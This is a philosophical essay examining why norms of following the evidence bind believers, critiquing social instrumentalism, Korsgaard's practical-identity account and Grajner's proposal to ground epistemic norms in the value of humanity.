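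In terms of McGrath's contrast between law and danger, the social account makes the norm of following the evidence resemble a parking law, which applies to Lee because a useful institution applies it to everyone. But if a friend showed Lee the temperature records, she would expect them to persuade him because of what they indicate about the climate. She wouldn't think she had to mention the community's interest in reliable testimony.

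### Communities that enforce bad norms

In a hypothetical village, people settle questions by reading omens and scold anyone who doesn't. The villagers share the same rules, believe the rules are reliable, and trust one another. They have all the coordination that Dogramaci describes, but it only spreads their mistakes. If a hundred of them read the same omen in the same way, their agreement is no better evidence of a flood than one villager's opinion.

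Suppose a girl in the village ignores the omens and measures the height of the river. If norms are binding simply because a community enforces them, she is the one forming her beliefs in a way she shouldn't. On the same view, a group of conspiracy theorists could make its own norms binding on its members by enforcing them.

Hannon and Woodard can resist this. They say that people are justified in holding each other to epistemic norms because the norms belong to a *legitimate* practice, and they judge norms by their usefulness. Since omens are useless for predicting floods, they could say that the village's rule has no authority. But then a norm's authority comes from its usefulness, and enforcement only gets people to comply. The girl's rule is the useful one, and nobody in the village enforces it. If it binds her neighbours anyway, the slogan is false. Otherwise the only standards that apply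 to them are their community's, and they are doing nothing wrong by those.

Usefulness to a community might not favour the norms we have either, because one member's baseless belief can lead others to many true ones. Suppose a chemist's baseless faith in her theory keeps her laboratory open, and five colleagues make discoveries there they would otherwise have missed. The community gains far more truth than it loses, but her faith is still unjustified. Hannon and Woodard could reply that no community could teach people to make such exceptions reliably. This is the rule utilitarian's answer, and like McGrath's defence of Kornblith, it depends on what people can learn to do.

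Dogramaci accepts a milder kind of variation. He thinks many different sets of rules would be reliable enough to serve us equally well, and that our promoting ours is "an arbitrary convention". In one of his examples, Rami infers Fermat's Last Theorem in a single step from an elementary axiom. We call this irrational, but a community of people like Rami might not. This does not justify the omen readers' rules, which are unreliable. But it implies that when we criticise Rami, whose inference is valid, we are criticising him for not reasoning as we do.

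### People who reject the community's goals

Peter Railton imagined an "anti-epistemologist", who is indifferent to truth and objects to following the evidence. Hannon and Woodard point out that hardly anyone could be like this without being worse off for it. His careless beliefs would have to leave all his plans unaffected and never turn into bad habits, and he would need to have no interest in whether other people's testimony was reliable. They say that such a person, if he existed, would have no reason to follow epistemic norms, although the norms would still apply to him.

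Derek Parfit held that blame is inappropriate if we think the person had no reason to act differently. Hannon and Woodard answer with another of Williams's examples, a man who is so nasty to his wife that no argument could move him to treat her better. We can call him nasty without establishing that he has a reason to change. They add that it may be worth telling the anti-epistemologist that he has a reason even though this is strictly false, as you might tell a nervous student that she will do well in her exam. The anti-epistemologist may improve if he cares at all about our approval.

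The example of the husband shows that we sometimes criticise people without first establishing that they have a reason to act differently, but it doesn't show that they are bound by the norm we apply. Suppose regular blackjack players groan at anyone who misplays a hand. Their groaning gives no new obligation to a man who is trying to lose money and doesn't care what they think. If he did care, he would have a reason to play properly, but only the kind of reason that instrumentalists already recognise.

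Like Willoughby, Hannon and Woodard can find no reason for a believer who truly has nothing to gain to follow the evidence. On their social account he still *ought* to follow it, but this "ought" means only that others may appropriately criticise him if he doesn't. That leaves Kornblith's question of why learning that a belief is unjustified gives a person a reason to abandon it, since the anti-epistemologist can agree that the criticism correctly applies the community's rules and still keep his belief.

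### Enforcement and authority

*Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?*, published in *Philosophy & Social Criticism* in October 2025, examines whether the social view can explain categorical authority. Hannon and Woodard have conceded that their version can't if such authority requires that everyone have a reason to follow the norms. Dyke's version offers more, but she would need to answer Willoughby. Hazlett explains epistemic norms by social conventions. *Categorical Norms and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse* similarly objects that conventions can make a norm inescapable but can't make it categorical.

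Some of the social account's appeal comes from the way people blame one another for their beliefs. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that because such blame is sometimes warranted, most forms of instrumentalism face a problem. Someone who merely frustrates her own plans seems foolish, but it is not obvious why the rest of us should have a complaint against her. If we depend on her for information, our complaint is legitimate.

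That complaint might support a reason based on fairness. The husband takes his doctor's word about his health and a stranger's word about the time of the last train, so he benefits from other people's care with evidence and arguably owes them the same care. This would be a real reason, whether or not he wanted to comply. But it would be a moral reason, and it would cover too little. He could meet this obligation by keeping quiet about his marriage, or by warning people not to rely on him about it, while still believing that his wife is faithful.

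Oliveira, in *Epistemic Consent and Doxastic Justification*, also turns to political philosophy, where people have long asked what gives a state authority over its citizens beyond the power to punish them. He looks to the commitments and concerns behind our practices of holding each other and ourselves accountable. Someone who is angry when her doctor guesses at a diagnosis has, in a sense, already accepted that guessing isn't good enough. This approach has a better chance of explaining authority than sanctions do, because it starts from something the person herself accepts. It would apply to almost everyone, though perhaps not to an anti-epistemologist who never complained about anyone's guesses.

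Scott (2023), in *Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?*, thinks the turn to communities was a mistake. He divides the too-few-reasons objection into two problems, one about people who are indifferent to the truth and one about people who want to avoid it. He argues that individual instrumentalism handles both better, partly because people don't control their beliefs at will. He thinks individual instrumentalists can learn from the social version, but that it loses what made instrumentalism attractive. He is right about the loss, because Kornblith could tell a person why *she* should care about the truth, whereas a community's need for reliable informants mainly explains why other people should want her to care.

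Williams's point about upbringing makes this more awkward. If the practice works best when people value accuracy for its own sake, a community has good reason to raise its children to do so. But one of those children may later learn from Hannon and Woodard that she was raised to value accuracy because her valuing it would be useful to others. She can then ask whether accuracy deserves the importance she gives it, and knowing that her concern for it has been useful to others won't answer that question.

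## Korsgaard's account of how identity gives reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes a lawyer who makes a similar discovery about her sense of justice. The lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later will, also valid, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it, though she would disapprove of herself if she did. But she has read David Hume and believes his explanation that people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts generally damage a system that benefits everyone. Suppressing the will would not damage that system, because nobody would find out.

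The lawyer's disapproval now seems to her poorly grounded. It may still be strong enough to stop her, but she would cure herself of it if she could, so it has no authority over her. Korsgaard doesn't conclude that the lawyer should go ahead because suppressing the will would be useful, since the lawyer can ask whether usefulness is really a reason, just as she can about her disapproval. Korsgaard wants to know what could bring such questions to an end.

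### Stepping back from an impulse

Korsgaard thinks the questions arise because human beings can pay attention to their own minds. Other animals want things and act, but a person can also notice that she wants something, and then she has to decide whether the desire gives her a reason to act. For Korsgaard, calling it a reason means that it has survived this scrutiny, a test philosophers call reflective endorsement. Hume applied the test to our moral feelings as a whole by asking whether we are better off with them. Korsgaard follows Kant in applying it to each impulse, because the lawyer's doubt was about a single act.

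Realists about reasons would end the questioning differently, by appealing to facts about what we ought to do that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, picks out several of Korsgaard's objections to realism. If we keep asking why we must do what is right, she argues, the realist simply declares that some things are authoritative. He doesn't explain why we should feel bound by such facts, and if our reasons came from outside us, we wouldn't be acting freely when we followed them. Realists have answered all of these objections, and Stern grants them to Korsgaard only for the sake of argument.

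Korsgaard's own answer begins with Kant's idea that a free will must give itself a law. It can't take one from outside, but without any principle it would have no reasons. She reads Kant's categorical imperative as requiring only that we act on principles we could will as laws. She illustrates the test with three principles adapted from Plato:

- I will keep my weapon because I want it for myself.
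- I will refuse to return *your* weapon because I want it for myself.
- I will refuse to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone.

Only the second is bad, although it has the same purpose as the first and the same action as the third. The fault must lie in how the action and the purpose fit together.

Unlike Kant, Korsgaard denies that this test is already a moral one. Someone could make it her law to act on whatever she wants at the moment, or to serve her own interests over her whole life. A moral person's law is one that all rational beings could agree to follow together. Which law a person gives herself depends on how she thinks of herself.

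### Practical identity

Korsgaard calls this self-conception a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life and actions worthwhile. Most people have many, such as being someone's friend, belonging to a religion or practising a profession. In Stern's example, a father feels an impulse to buy a toy that would make his daughter happy. He counts this impulse as a reason because it fits his identity as her father. A man who attached no value to being a father would get no reasons from it.

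For Korsgaard, obligations come from what an identity forbids. She notes that we can say "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" without adding an "ought", because the role already contains the rule. People also say they couldn't live with themselves if they did a certain thing. If doing it would destroy a fundamental part of someone's identity, and she would rather die than do it, Korsgaard says her obligation not to do it is unconditional.

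Korsgaard thinks reflection has authority over people, which shows in the guilt and regret they feel when they ignore it. A psychiatrist can still gossip about a patient after deciding that she mustn't, but she then breaks a rule that she herself accepts. Hannon and Woodard could say only that others may criticise her for breaking a norm.

One might worry that someone who makes a law for herself can also repeal it. An example in Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) suggests a reply. If Korsgaard decides to write a book, she commits herself to working on it even on days when she would prefer to do something else. She can abandon the project only if she changes her mind about whether it is worth doing, not just because she doesn't feel like working on it.

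The reply shows how a self-imposed law can bind someone despite her moods. It doesn't show that the law still binds her after she sincerely changes her mind, and Korsgaard agrees that people give up even important identities. A Capulet who falls in love with a Montague may decide that being a Capulet doesn't matter. A pacifist may leave her church because she now thinks her country's cause is worth fighting for.

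### Acting as one person

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that acting on principles also makes someone a single agent. *The Activity of Reason* (Korsgaard 2009) contrasts walking, which comes from the person as a whole, with twitching, which comes from a muscle, and slipping, which comes from the ice. If a person's movements resulted only from whichever impulse was strongest, she would be a heap of impulses with nobody in charge. She becomes the author of her actions by acting on a principle that settles which impulses to follow.

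This sounds paradoxical, because it seems that someone must already exist to make herself into anything. Korsgaard compares the process to the life of an animal. A giraffe keeps itself alive by doing what giraffes do, and so goes on being a giraffe. Likewise, a person takes on an identity by acting in accordance with it, rather than by first choosing it and then looking up its rules. A new father who gets up at three in the morning because the baby is crying is acting as a father and, by doing so, becoming one.

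The view also has to allow for bad actions, since people often act on conflicting principles. Korsgaard treats self-constitution as something people can do well or badly, just as a builder can build a house that leaks. Critics have asked why anyone should mind being a "shmagent", a creature that falls just short of being an agent in her sense. The same question arises for other theories of this type.

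### The argument for the value of humanity

So far, a person could have any identity that holds her together, including an egoist's or that of the Mafioso whom one of Korsgaard's critics put to her. To reach morality, Korsgaard argues that anyone who values a particular identity is committed to valuing her own humanity. The argument, on pages 118 to 123 of *The Sources of Normativity*, goes roughly as follows:

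1. Because people are reflective, they can't act without taking something to be a reason.
2. A person can take something to be a reason only if it fits a practical identity that she values.
3. She could give up most of her particular identities, but she can't do without having some identity or other.
4. So part of her reason to live up to her particular identities comes from her being human, a reflective animal that needs reasons to act and to live.
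5. That need can give her a reason only if she thinks it matters, which means valuing herself as human.
6. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act at all.

Grajner quotes a version of the conclusion in which she must "endorse" her humanity, but the word in the book is "value". The difference matters little, because a practical identity is by definition one that a person values.

Korsgaard illustrates the fourth and fifth steps with a communitarian, someone who thinks people need ties to particular communities and that life is meaningless without them. His plea is on behalf of all human beings and doesn't depend on his own ties to his village or church. He therefore already assumes that it matters whether human beings get what they need.

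Even if the argument works, each person has shown only that she must value *her own* humanity. Korsgaard extends it to other people using Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language. She claims that reasons can't be private either, so other people's reasons must count for us. Stern reports that this has convinced few critics. An egoist's reasons aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense, because other people can understand them without acting on them.

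We might also have to value something that isn't valuable. Stern connects this problem with Barry Stroud's objection to transcendental arguments, which start from something we can't deny, such as that we act, and work back to what makes it possible. Stroud thinks they can show only what we must believe. Korsgaard accepts this limitation but doesn't think it matters, because values, like colours, are visible only from a certain point of view. We can't find value except by deciding what to do, just as we couldn't find the colours a person sees by cracking open his skull. Stern quotes Allan Gibbard in defence of this view, who says that whether humanity is valuable is just the question of whether to value it. This is a reasonable reply, provided that people can't act without valuing their humanity.

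### Could a person stop at the identity she has?

Critics have focused on whether valuing a particular identity commits anyone to valuing humanity. Grajner calls this the Achilles' heel of the argument. Someone might take her own identity as authoritative "on no basis at all" and ask why she should value humanity.

Stern develops the objection with the example of a loving son. The son knows that his identity is contingent, since he might not have been a loving son with a different upbringing. Suppose someone suggests that he stop wasting time on visits to his sick mother and become a ruthless city trader. This gives him no reason to doubt his identity, because the trader's reasons would be reasons for him only if he had already stopped being a loving son. He might reconsider if he learned that his visits were making his mother worse, but that reason would come from his being a loving son.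 Stern concludes that Korsgaard hasn't shown that only humanity can end the questions.

Korsgaard could answer that having no reason to give up an identity is different from having a reason to keep it, so the son can still ask why being a loving son matters. He would naturally answer that she is his mother. It would be strange for him to say that he needs some identity or other, since becoming a trader would meet that need equally well. Korsgaard claims only that *part* of the force of his reasons comes from this need. The critic can reply that the son seems to have all the reason he requires without that part.

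According to Grajner, Korsgaard replies that people who refuse to value humanity at all would have to give up the idea that there are any reasons for action. She admits that philosophical argument alone can't settle whether to do that. In her view, value exists only if life is worth living, which depends on what we do. Grajner mentions critics who object that if valuing our lives can end the questioning without further justification, then so can our practical identities, because they seem to contain everything we value about our lives.

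Langton (2007) discusses someone close to the sceptic's position, Maria von Herbert, an Austrian woman who wrote to Kant in despair after a love affair had gone wrong. Maria values neither herself nor anything else, and she begs Kant for something to relieve an "intolerable emptiness". Her case raises two problems for Korsgaard. The first is that Maria acted for a reason when she wrote the letter, even though she valued nothing. Korsgaard could reply that by asking for help Maria showed that she still cared what became of her. The second problem, which is harder, is to explain why Maria matters, as most of us would say she does, even if she can't see it. If value comes from valuing, Maria's value has to come from the rest of us, and Korsgaard then needs the disputed step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's.

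*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, published in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*, responds to three critics, Langton, Sangiovanni and Guyer. It takes up Kant's idea that autonomous choice has value because we are free, rational animals and freedom is objectively valuable. Maria would have such value whatever she thought of herself, but one would need to explain carefully how it differs from the realism that Korsgaard rejects.

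### Stern's defence

Stern gives up the argument that only humanity can end the questioning, but he defends another that he also finds in Korsgaard, which resembles one she attributes to Kant. If you choose to eat chocolate cake, you must think it good in some way. But the cake has no value in itself, and desiring it isn't enough either, because someone with bulimia may desire cake without regarding it as good. You must think that it is good *for you*, and this makes it worth choosing only if you matter.

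Stern sees two dangers in this simple version. You might conclude that you matter because you are you, which would be conceit. Or Satan might reason the same way and conclude that his devilish nature is valuable.

He therefore puts practical identity in place of desire. The father thinks he has reason to buy the toy because he values being a father. Being a father has no value in itself, so he must value it because identities like this give him reasons and values to live by. He must then think it important to lead a life with that rational structure, and so must value himself as a rational agent. This avoids both of the earlier problems. The father isn't valuing himself merely for being himself, and if Satan goes through the same steps, he has to value only his rationality.

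Stern acknowledges that his version depends heavily on Korsgaard's case against realism. He cites T. M. Scanlon and Samuel Kerstein for the opposing view that some things are worth choosing in themselves. If knowledge were valuable in itself, for example, a person could have reason to seek it without first valuing herself. John Skorupski likewise asks whether there might be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless.

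Rejecting realism may not be enough, though. Even if nothing has value until someone values it, it doesn't follow that a father can value fatherhood only for what it contributes to a rationally structured life. He might simply value it, and on an anti-realist view that could be all there is to its having value for him. Stern has shown that conceit and devilishness don't follow from the argument, but he hasn't ruled out the person who values her own identity and goes no further.

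### Korsgaard's second look

By 2021, Korsgaard had decided that she hadn't paid enough attention to what valuing something involves. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she considers the objection that whatever makes other things valuable need not be valuable itself. She replies that she no longer needs a general principle that it must be. We normally show that we value people by treating their interests and choices as worth promoting or respecting. If you pursue something just because it is in your interest, you are treating yourself in the same way, and so you already value yourself.

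This works well for the toaster buyer, who wants a toaster because it will make *her* happy. It works less well for the loving son, who visits his mother for her sake. By the same test, his visits show that he values her, but they don't show whether he also values himself.

Another objection is that a person could value her own humanity without caring about anyone else's. Korsgaard answers by distinguishing a valuable property from a normative standing, a status that gives someone certain rights or powers. Intelligence is a valuable property, and a man might avoid drugs that cause brain damage to protect his own intelligence while caring nothing for other people's. Citizenship is a standing, so if I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, and you answer that you are one too, I can't reply that only *my* citizenship counts. Korsgaard thinks humanity resembles citizenship. When we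 treat our aims as good, we claim a right to decide what is worth pursuing. We claim this right as rational beings, so we have to allow it to every other rational being.

She admits that people might raise many concerns about the argument. The most obvious is whether people who choose things claim a right of this kind. Someone who buys a toaster may expect others not to snatch it from her, but an egoist could say that she simply wants it and will try to keep it, like someone who takes a seat on an empty train without claiming that anybody must let her have it. The comparison with voting shows what follows if we claim the right, but not that we must claim it in order to act.

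Korsgaard also denies that valuing our moral nature means thinking ourselves superior to other animals. A man can think it very important to be a good father without looking down on men who have no children. She adds that when people pursue their own good, they treat themselves as mattering simply because things can go well or badly for them, and that other animals share that status. So by 2021 she thinks the capacity to reflect is only part of what we value in ourselves. The duties that depend on this capacity include developing our abilities, which she compares to taking care to be a well-informed voter.

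### What Korsgaard says about belief

Grajner says that Korsgaard's writings don't consider an account of epistemic norms modelled on her theory of moral obligation. But she does discuss belief in *The Sources of Normativity*, where the passage about stepping back from a desire begins with perception: "I perceive, and I find myself with a powerful impulse to believe." She then steps back and asks whether the perception is really a reason to believe. Thomas Nagel noticed the parallel in his comment on her lectures, *Universality and the Reflective Self* (1996), where he writes that only beliefs and acts, or intentions, face us with the problem of choice.

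The book says little more about this, but Korsgaard returns to it at length in *The Activity of Reason*. She defines a reason as a ground of belief or action that the believer or agent has endorsed. An animal's instincts present it with a world already sorted into food, predators and mates. People can question how the world appears to them, which leaves them with a heap of experiences they have to put together themselves. The principles of reason unify the self in action, and in belief they unify a person's picture of the world so that she can find her way around and act effectively.

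Suppose a woman believes there is a well behind the barn because she saw it. If she takes herself to have perceived a real object, she has to think that she would see it again if she came back tomorrow and nothing had changed, and that someone else standing in the right place would see it too. So "I saw it" can't be a reason for her alone. If she refused to accept this, she could no longer think of her experiences as experiences *of* anything. Korsgaard calls thinking of one's experiences in this way conceiving of oneself as a knower.

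She also thinks that believing is something people do. To believe something is to commit yourself to affirming it, reasoning from it, accepting what follows from it and acting as if it were true. She therefore disagrees with philosophers such as John Broome, who hold that rationality only forbids certain combinations of attitudes. On Broome's view, if you believe one thing and believe that it implies another, you must not also reject the second. You needn't accept it, because you might give up one of your original beliefs instead. Korsgaard compares this to a chef who won't tell you to salt the tomatoes and mushrooms, because you might have put in black olives by mistake. His recipe says only that either you should add salt or you should already have added olives by mistake, which doesn't tell you what to do next. Korsgaard thinks rules of reasoning have to tell a person what to think next,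 given what she already believes.

Grajner's statement therefore needs a qualification. Korsgaard does explain why the principles governing belief have authority, and her explanation gives a role to how a person conceives of herself. But she doesn't base that authority on the value of humanity, and a knower in her sense isn't quite a practical identity. Being a parent gives someone reasons that other people lack, whereas Korsgaard argues that a reason for belief must hold for everyone. Grajner adds the idea that epistemic norms bind us because we value ourselves as rational believers, and ultimately because humanity is valuable.

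Korsgaard claims that without a unified picture of the world we couldn't think about a world or act in it at all. She doesn't say that we should form one because it helps us get what we want, though instrumentalists might find parts of her account of belief appealing. For example, she compares ways of conceptualising the world to maps. A tourist on foot wants little drawings of the buildings, while someone driving across the country wants towns marked as dots, and neither map is truer than the other.

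It isn't clear what this implies for Lee, the agnostic about climate change. Korsgaard says she can't argue for particular rational principles in the article, and the ones she discusses concern logic, space, time and causation. Lee can accept all of these. He believes the temperature records are accurate, but they don't entail that humans are changing the climate, so he can suspend judgement without contradicting himself. His picture of the world has a gap, as everyone's does, but he can find his way around well without filling it.

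## Epistemic norms grounded in identity and the value of humanity

Korsgaard traced the remark "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" to an identity that the speaker values. Grajner thinks people reject beliefs in the same way. He imagines asking himself whether to believe that human beings aren't changing the climate. His first reaction is to reject the belief outright, because disregarding trustworthy experts would conflict with his view of himself as a rational being who bases beliefs on adequate evidence.

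Grajner calls this self-conception an epistemic identity. It governs which apparent evidence a person takes at face value and what she believes. He thinks epistemic identities vary less than practical ones, such as belonging to a religion, though expertise and social position make some difference. A climatologist may expect herself to check how the thermometers were calibrated, while a layman may expect himself only to listen to the climatologist.

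Most beliefs form involuntarily, and Grajner thinks people reflect on only a few of them, mainly those that run into counterevidence or matter in practice. Epistemic norms guide this reflection. His account does not use Korsgaard's moral test of whether all rational beings could agree to act on a principle together. He also does not commit himself to the idea that the human will creates facts about evidence.

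The climate example suits Grajner well because the belief is publicly contested and has moral overtones. Hardly anyone would say they couldn't live with themselves if they believed, against the evidence, that Bertrand Russell was right-handed. It also seems likely that Grajner rejects climate denial because the evidence is against it, and would think less of himself for accepting it because he would be ignoring that evidence. If so, his reaction shows that he already accepts the norm, but it doesn't explain why the norm binds him.

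Nobody seems to have published a reply to Grajner's paper since it appeared in April 2026. The objections here, including these two, are therefore new, except those that a named author has raised about a related view.

### Three possible sources of authority

Grajner agrees that something must give an epistemic identity its authority, and he considers three answers. One is that it has authority simply because it is someone's identity. He concedes that such an identity might motivate that person, but doubts that it is worth caring about for its own sake. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, he compares caring about an identity in this way to a fetish, because the concern would be directed at the wrong object.

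Another answer is that people need epistemic norms for practical reasoning. Suppose Grajner wants a coffee, remembers that the café near his office closes in half an hour, and concludes that he should leave now. He has to rely on the evidence norm to reach that conclusion. On this view, people should care about agency, their ability to act for reasons, so they should care about the norms it depends on. Grajner thinks this answer meets both of his conditions, motivation and authority, but he rejects it because he thinks agency is valuable only as a means to other goods. The answer therefore gives only a conditional reason, which can't end the reflective regress, the series of "why should I care about that?" questions.

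He therefore chooses a third answer, that an epistemic identity is part of a person's identity as a human being, which gets its authority from the value of humanity. He thinks no further justification is needed, because humanity is unconditionally valuable.

The difference between agency and humanity is less clear than this argument requires. Someone who decides to get a coffee is using the capacity to set ends, which is part of what Kantians mean by humanity. If using this capacity has only instrumental value, Grajner has to explain why the capacity is valuable unconditionally. He could say that humanity is a status that people have even when they are asleep or too ill to do anything. But people also keep that status however badly they reason, so it is much harder to see why its value would support epistemic norms than why someone who wants a coffee needs evidence.

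### What grounding adds

Korsgaard's critics deny that people who value their own identities must also value humanity. Grajner accepts this criticism and proposes instead that the value of humanity *grounds* the value of our identities, whether or not we value humanity.

When one fact grounds another, the second holds because of the first, though the first doesn't cause it. For example, many philosophers think physical states ground mental ones. Grounding runs in only one direction, and nothing grounds itself. It also passes along a chain, so if humanity grounds the value of an identity, and the identity grounds the authority of a reason, then humanity grounds the authority of the reason. Like causation, grounding doesn't depend on anyone knowing about it.

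Grajner illustrates this with {Socrates}, the set whose only member is Socrates. The set exists because Socrates does, not the other way round. Someone who says that the set exists but Socrates doesn't is making a mistake, and Grajner thinks that someone who values her identity but denies the value of humanity makes a similar one. The loving son who visits his mother without a thought for humanity is not the problem for Grajner that he was for Korsgaard, who needed him to value humanity.

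In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

1. A person's epistemic identity grounds the authority of her epistemic reasons.
2. Her epistemic identity is part of her identity as a human being.
3. The value of humanity grounds the value of her identity as a human being.
4. Humanity is unconditionally valuable.
5. So humanity is the source of the authority of epistemic norms.

The comparison with Socrates explains what step 3 means, but gives us no reason to believe it. Anyone who understands what a set is can see that {Socrates} depends on Socrates. But the loving son could understand what it is to be a son and still say that his visits matter because his mother does. Grajner says only that the son is mistaken *if* step 3 is true. He justifies using grounding by saying that values depend on other facts, and not the reverse. This leaves open which facts they depend on, so an instrumentalist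 could say that an epistemic identity is valuable because it is useful.

Grajner also says that humanity can "transmit its value to our identities". The example doesn't support this either, because the set exists because Socrates does but doesn't have his wisdom. This matters because the move from step 2 to the conclusion assumes that if a person's human identity is valuable, the epistemic part of it must be valuable too.

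Step 4 is an assumption, and Grajner says it is compatible with any account of how humanity comes to be valuable, including the view, which Korsgaard still held in 2021, that we should explain value in terms of valuing. But if humanity's value depends on the person's own valuing, Grajner has to show that she would value humanity on reflection, which is the claim he wanted to avoid. If humanity is valuable whatever she thinks, even on reflection, she can ask why its value should matter to her.

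### Wishful thinking is human too

Step 2 also has a problem. Suppose a father believes, against strong evidence, that his son didn't cheat in an exam. His wishful thinking is at least as typically human as the examiner's care with the evidence. If everything typically human shared in the value of humanity, the father's way of forming beliefs would have as much authority as the examiner's.

Grajner could reply that wishful thinking is rarely part of an identity in Korsgaard's sense, because few people value themselves as wishful thinkers. However, the father may well value himself as a loyal parent who believes in his son, so this reply doesn't yet favour the examiner.

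He would do better to rely on the meaning of "humanity". If humanity is the capacity to reflect, then being a rational believer is connected with it in a way that wishful thinking isn't. But people can use a capacity badly. Korsgaard says that when she calls human beings the only moral animals, she means that their actions can be good or bad, not that they are good. Similarly, the father might reflect for a long time and decide that loyalty matters more than the examiner's report. He would have used his capacity to reflect, and we can't conclude from its value that he should have used it differently.

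Korsgaard's account of valuing suggests a reply. She points out that someone who values poetry cares about what makes it good, so her disdain for doggerel shows that she values poetry as much as her admiration for John Donne does. We could similarly say that someone who values herself as a believer cares whether she believes well, and so disdains wishful thinking. But Korsgaard adds that valuing something in this way means accepting its standards as your own. A person can know that some ballet performances are good and others bad without caring about ballet. So the reply explains only why epistemic norms have authority for people who already care about believing well, whereas Grajner wants them to have authority for everyone.

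A similar difficulty affects step 1. Lee, the agnostic about climate change, doesn't care whether his beliefs on the subject match the evidence. If an epistemic identity is a way of thinking about oneself, Lee's may not cover the climate, and then the temperature records give him no reason to form a belief about it. Grajner would then face the too-few-reasons objection himself. If instead every human being is a rational believer whatever she thinks of herself, Lee is included, but this fact about him needn't motivate him to follow the evidence. Grajner needs epistemic identity to be a self-conception in order to explain motivation, but he also needs everyone to have it in order to explain the norms' authority.

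Perhaps Lee has the right self-conception but fails to apply it consistently. This is plausible for most real people, and Grajner says something similar about conspiracy theorists.

### Motivation without valuing humanity

Grajner's condition that reasons must motivate may seem to rule out his own view, because he allows that someone can have epistemic reasons without caring about humanity.

It doesn't, because what grounds a reason need not motivate anyone. A nurse may double-check a dose because she prides herself on being careful, but her carefulness matters because patients could die. Similarly, a believer's epistemic identity could motivate her to follow the evidence, while humanity gives that identity its authority. This also protects Grajner from his own charge of fetishism. On his view, nobody has to think about humanity to have a reason to follow the evidence about a cat, though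 it would be odd to follow it out of concern for humanity.

Grounding epistemic norms in a person's identity as a rational believer works until she asks why she should care about being one, which is the question Grajner set out to answer. He says she should care about humanity. If she asks why, he can tell her that humanity is valuable and that she is mistaken to doubt it. That ends the chain of grounds, but the regress was supposed to be a series of questions, and she can keep asking them.

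Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, calls this problem "normative alienation". It occurs when norms that supposedly bind us have nothing to do with us. They might fail to motivate us, lack authority for us as rational agents, or be impossible for us to identify. On Samuel's reading, Korsgaard's main aim was to avoid this by deriving moral reasons from the capacity people use when they ask what to do. She mocked realists for supposing that we had noticed normative entities "wafting by". If humanity is valuable even for people who see no value in it after thinking hard, its value looks much like one of those entities.

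In 2023, before Grajner did, Callahan applied Korsgaard's question about the source of authority to epistemic reasons. She thinks answers that appeal only to something outside the believer come down to "You just ought to", like a tired parent's reply to a child who doesn't see why she has to wash her hands. The problem with answers that appeal only to the believer's own commitments is that they would give someone with strange enough commitments good reason to believe strange things.

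Callahan therefore combines the two, holding that evidence binds a person when her own commitments favour following it and following it is also objectively good. She compares this to Susan Wolf's view that a meaningful life requires being attracted to things that are worth the attraction. Grajner's account would fit this pattern well, and meet his condition about motivation, if the believer's identity supplied the commitment and humanity supplied the value. But Grajner would have to accept Callahan's verdict that if Lee's deepest commitments didn't favour following the evidence, Lee would have no binding reason to believe in climate change. Lee would have no binding reason to remain agnostic either, since his commitments alone can't make his agnosticism right.

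### From identity to evidence and truth

Thomas Nagel, in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asked Korsgaard how a person who steps back from her impulses determines what her reasons are. When a baby cries at night, the answer depends partly on identity, because the father has a reason to get up and a neighbour can go back to sleep. But the temperature records support the same conclusion for both of them. Someone's identity as a rational believer gives her a reason to follow the evidence, but it doesn't explain why these records are evidence of a changing climate.

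Grajner can leave that explanation to a theory of evidence and say that identity only makes the evidence binding. This partly answers McGrath's point that particular reasons need their own explanation. Someone who sees his cat on the bookshelf can give that as his reason for no longer thinking it is outside. He doesn't need to mention his self-respect, because his identity gives the reason its authority but isn't itself the reason.

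It is harder to explain how strong the reason is. One mistaken belief about a cat would hardly destroy anyone's self-image as a rational believer, yet seeing the cat seems to be a conclusive reason to believe it is there. Grajner could reply that a rational believer proportions her beliefs to her evidence, so the clearer the evidence, the further she falls short by ignoring it. This is better than the instrumentalist's appeal to useful habits, because it makes the reason as strong as the evidence. But it works only because we have defined a rational believer as someone who follows the evidence norm. The reason's strength therefore comes from the norm, and we still need to know why this identity has authority when others don't.

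Grajner's account of truth raises the same question. He acknowledges that truth seems unrelated to the value of humanity. He replies that epistemic identities are sensitive to signs of truth, and therefore contain only norms that tend to lead to true beliefs. This makes the link to truth part of the description of an epistemic identity, but it doesn't explain why the value of humanity should support that identity rather than one that favours comforting or loyal beliefs. Kornblith could explain why truth matters to the toaster buyer, who needs it to choose well. Grajner can agree that truth is useful in this way, but if he used that to explain the norms' authority, he would be giving the practical answer he rejected.

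The idea of holding oneself together as a single person cannot supply a norm of truth either. In *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, Graves (2020) argues that the duty to make one's commitments fit together is too weak to account for norms by itself. Someone with a faulty proof of God's existence might consistently accept everything that follows from it, and a crook can consistently carry out a dishonest plan. Graves thinks our judgements must also answer to the things they are about. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who points out that if you call a coin copper, you commit yourself to its melting at 1084°C, even if you don't know copper's melting point.

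Korsgaard's claim that a knower must think of her experiences as experiences *of* objects could give Grajner a similar constraint. But then the connection with truth would come from what it is to judge or know something, not from the value of the person who does it.

### Believers that don't reflect

Other animals have beliefs but, on Korsgaard's view, can't reflect on whether to hold them. Kornblith's norms, as McGrath reads them, would bind apes if apes use beliefs to weigh costs and benefits. Grajner's norms presumably don't bind them, because an animal that can't reflect on its beliefs has no conception of itself as a rational believer.

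This view implies, plausibly, that epistemic norms have no authority over other animals. Korsgaard describes an antelope that a lion is about to attack. In a sense the antelope has a reason to run faster, though she doesn't know it. Korsgaard thinks animals have reasons that depend on their interests, but that standards for using a distinctively human capacity well are irrelevant to them. An antelope that ignores a rustle in the grass may die, but it would be strange to say that she believed something she ought not to have.

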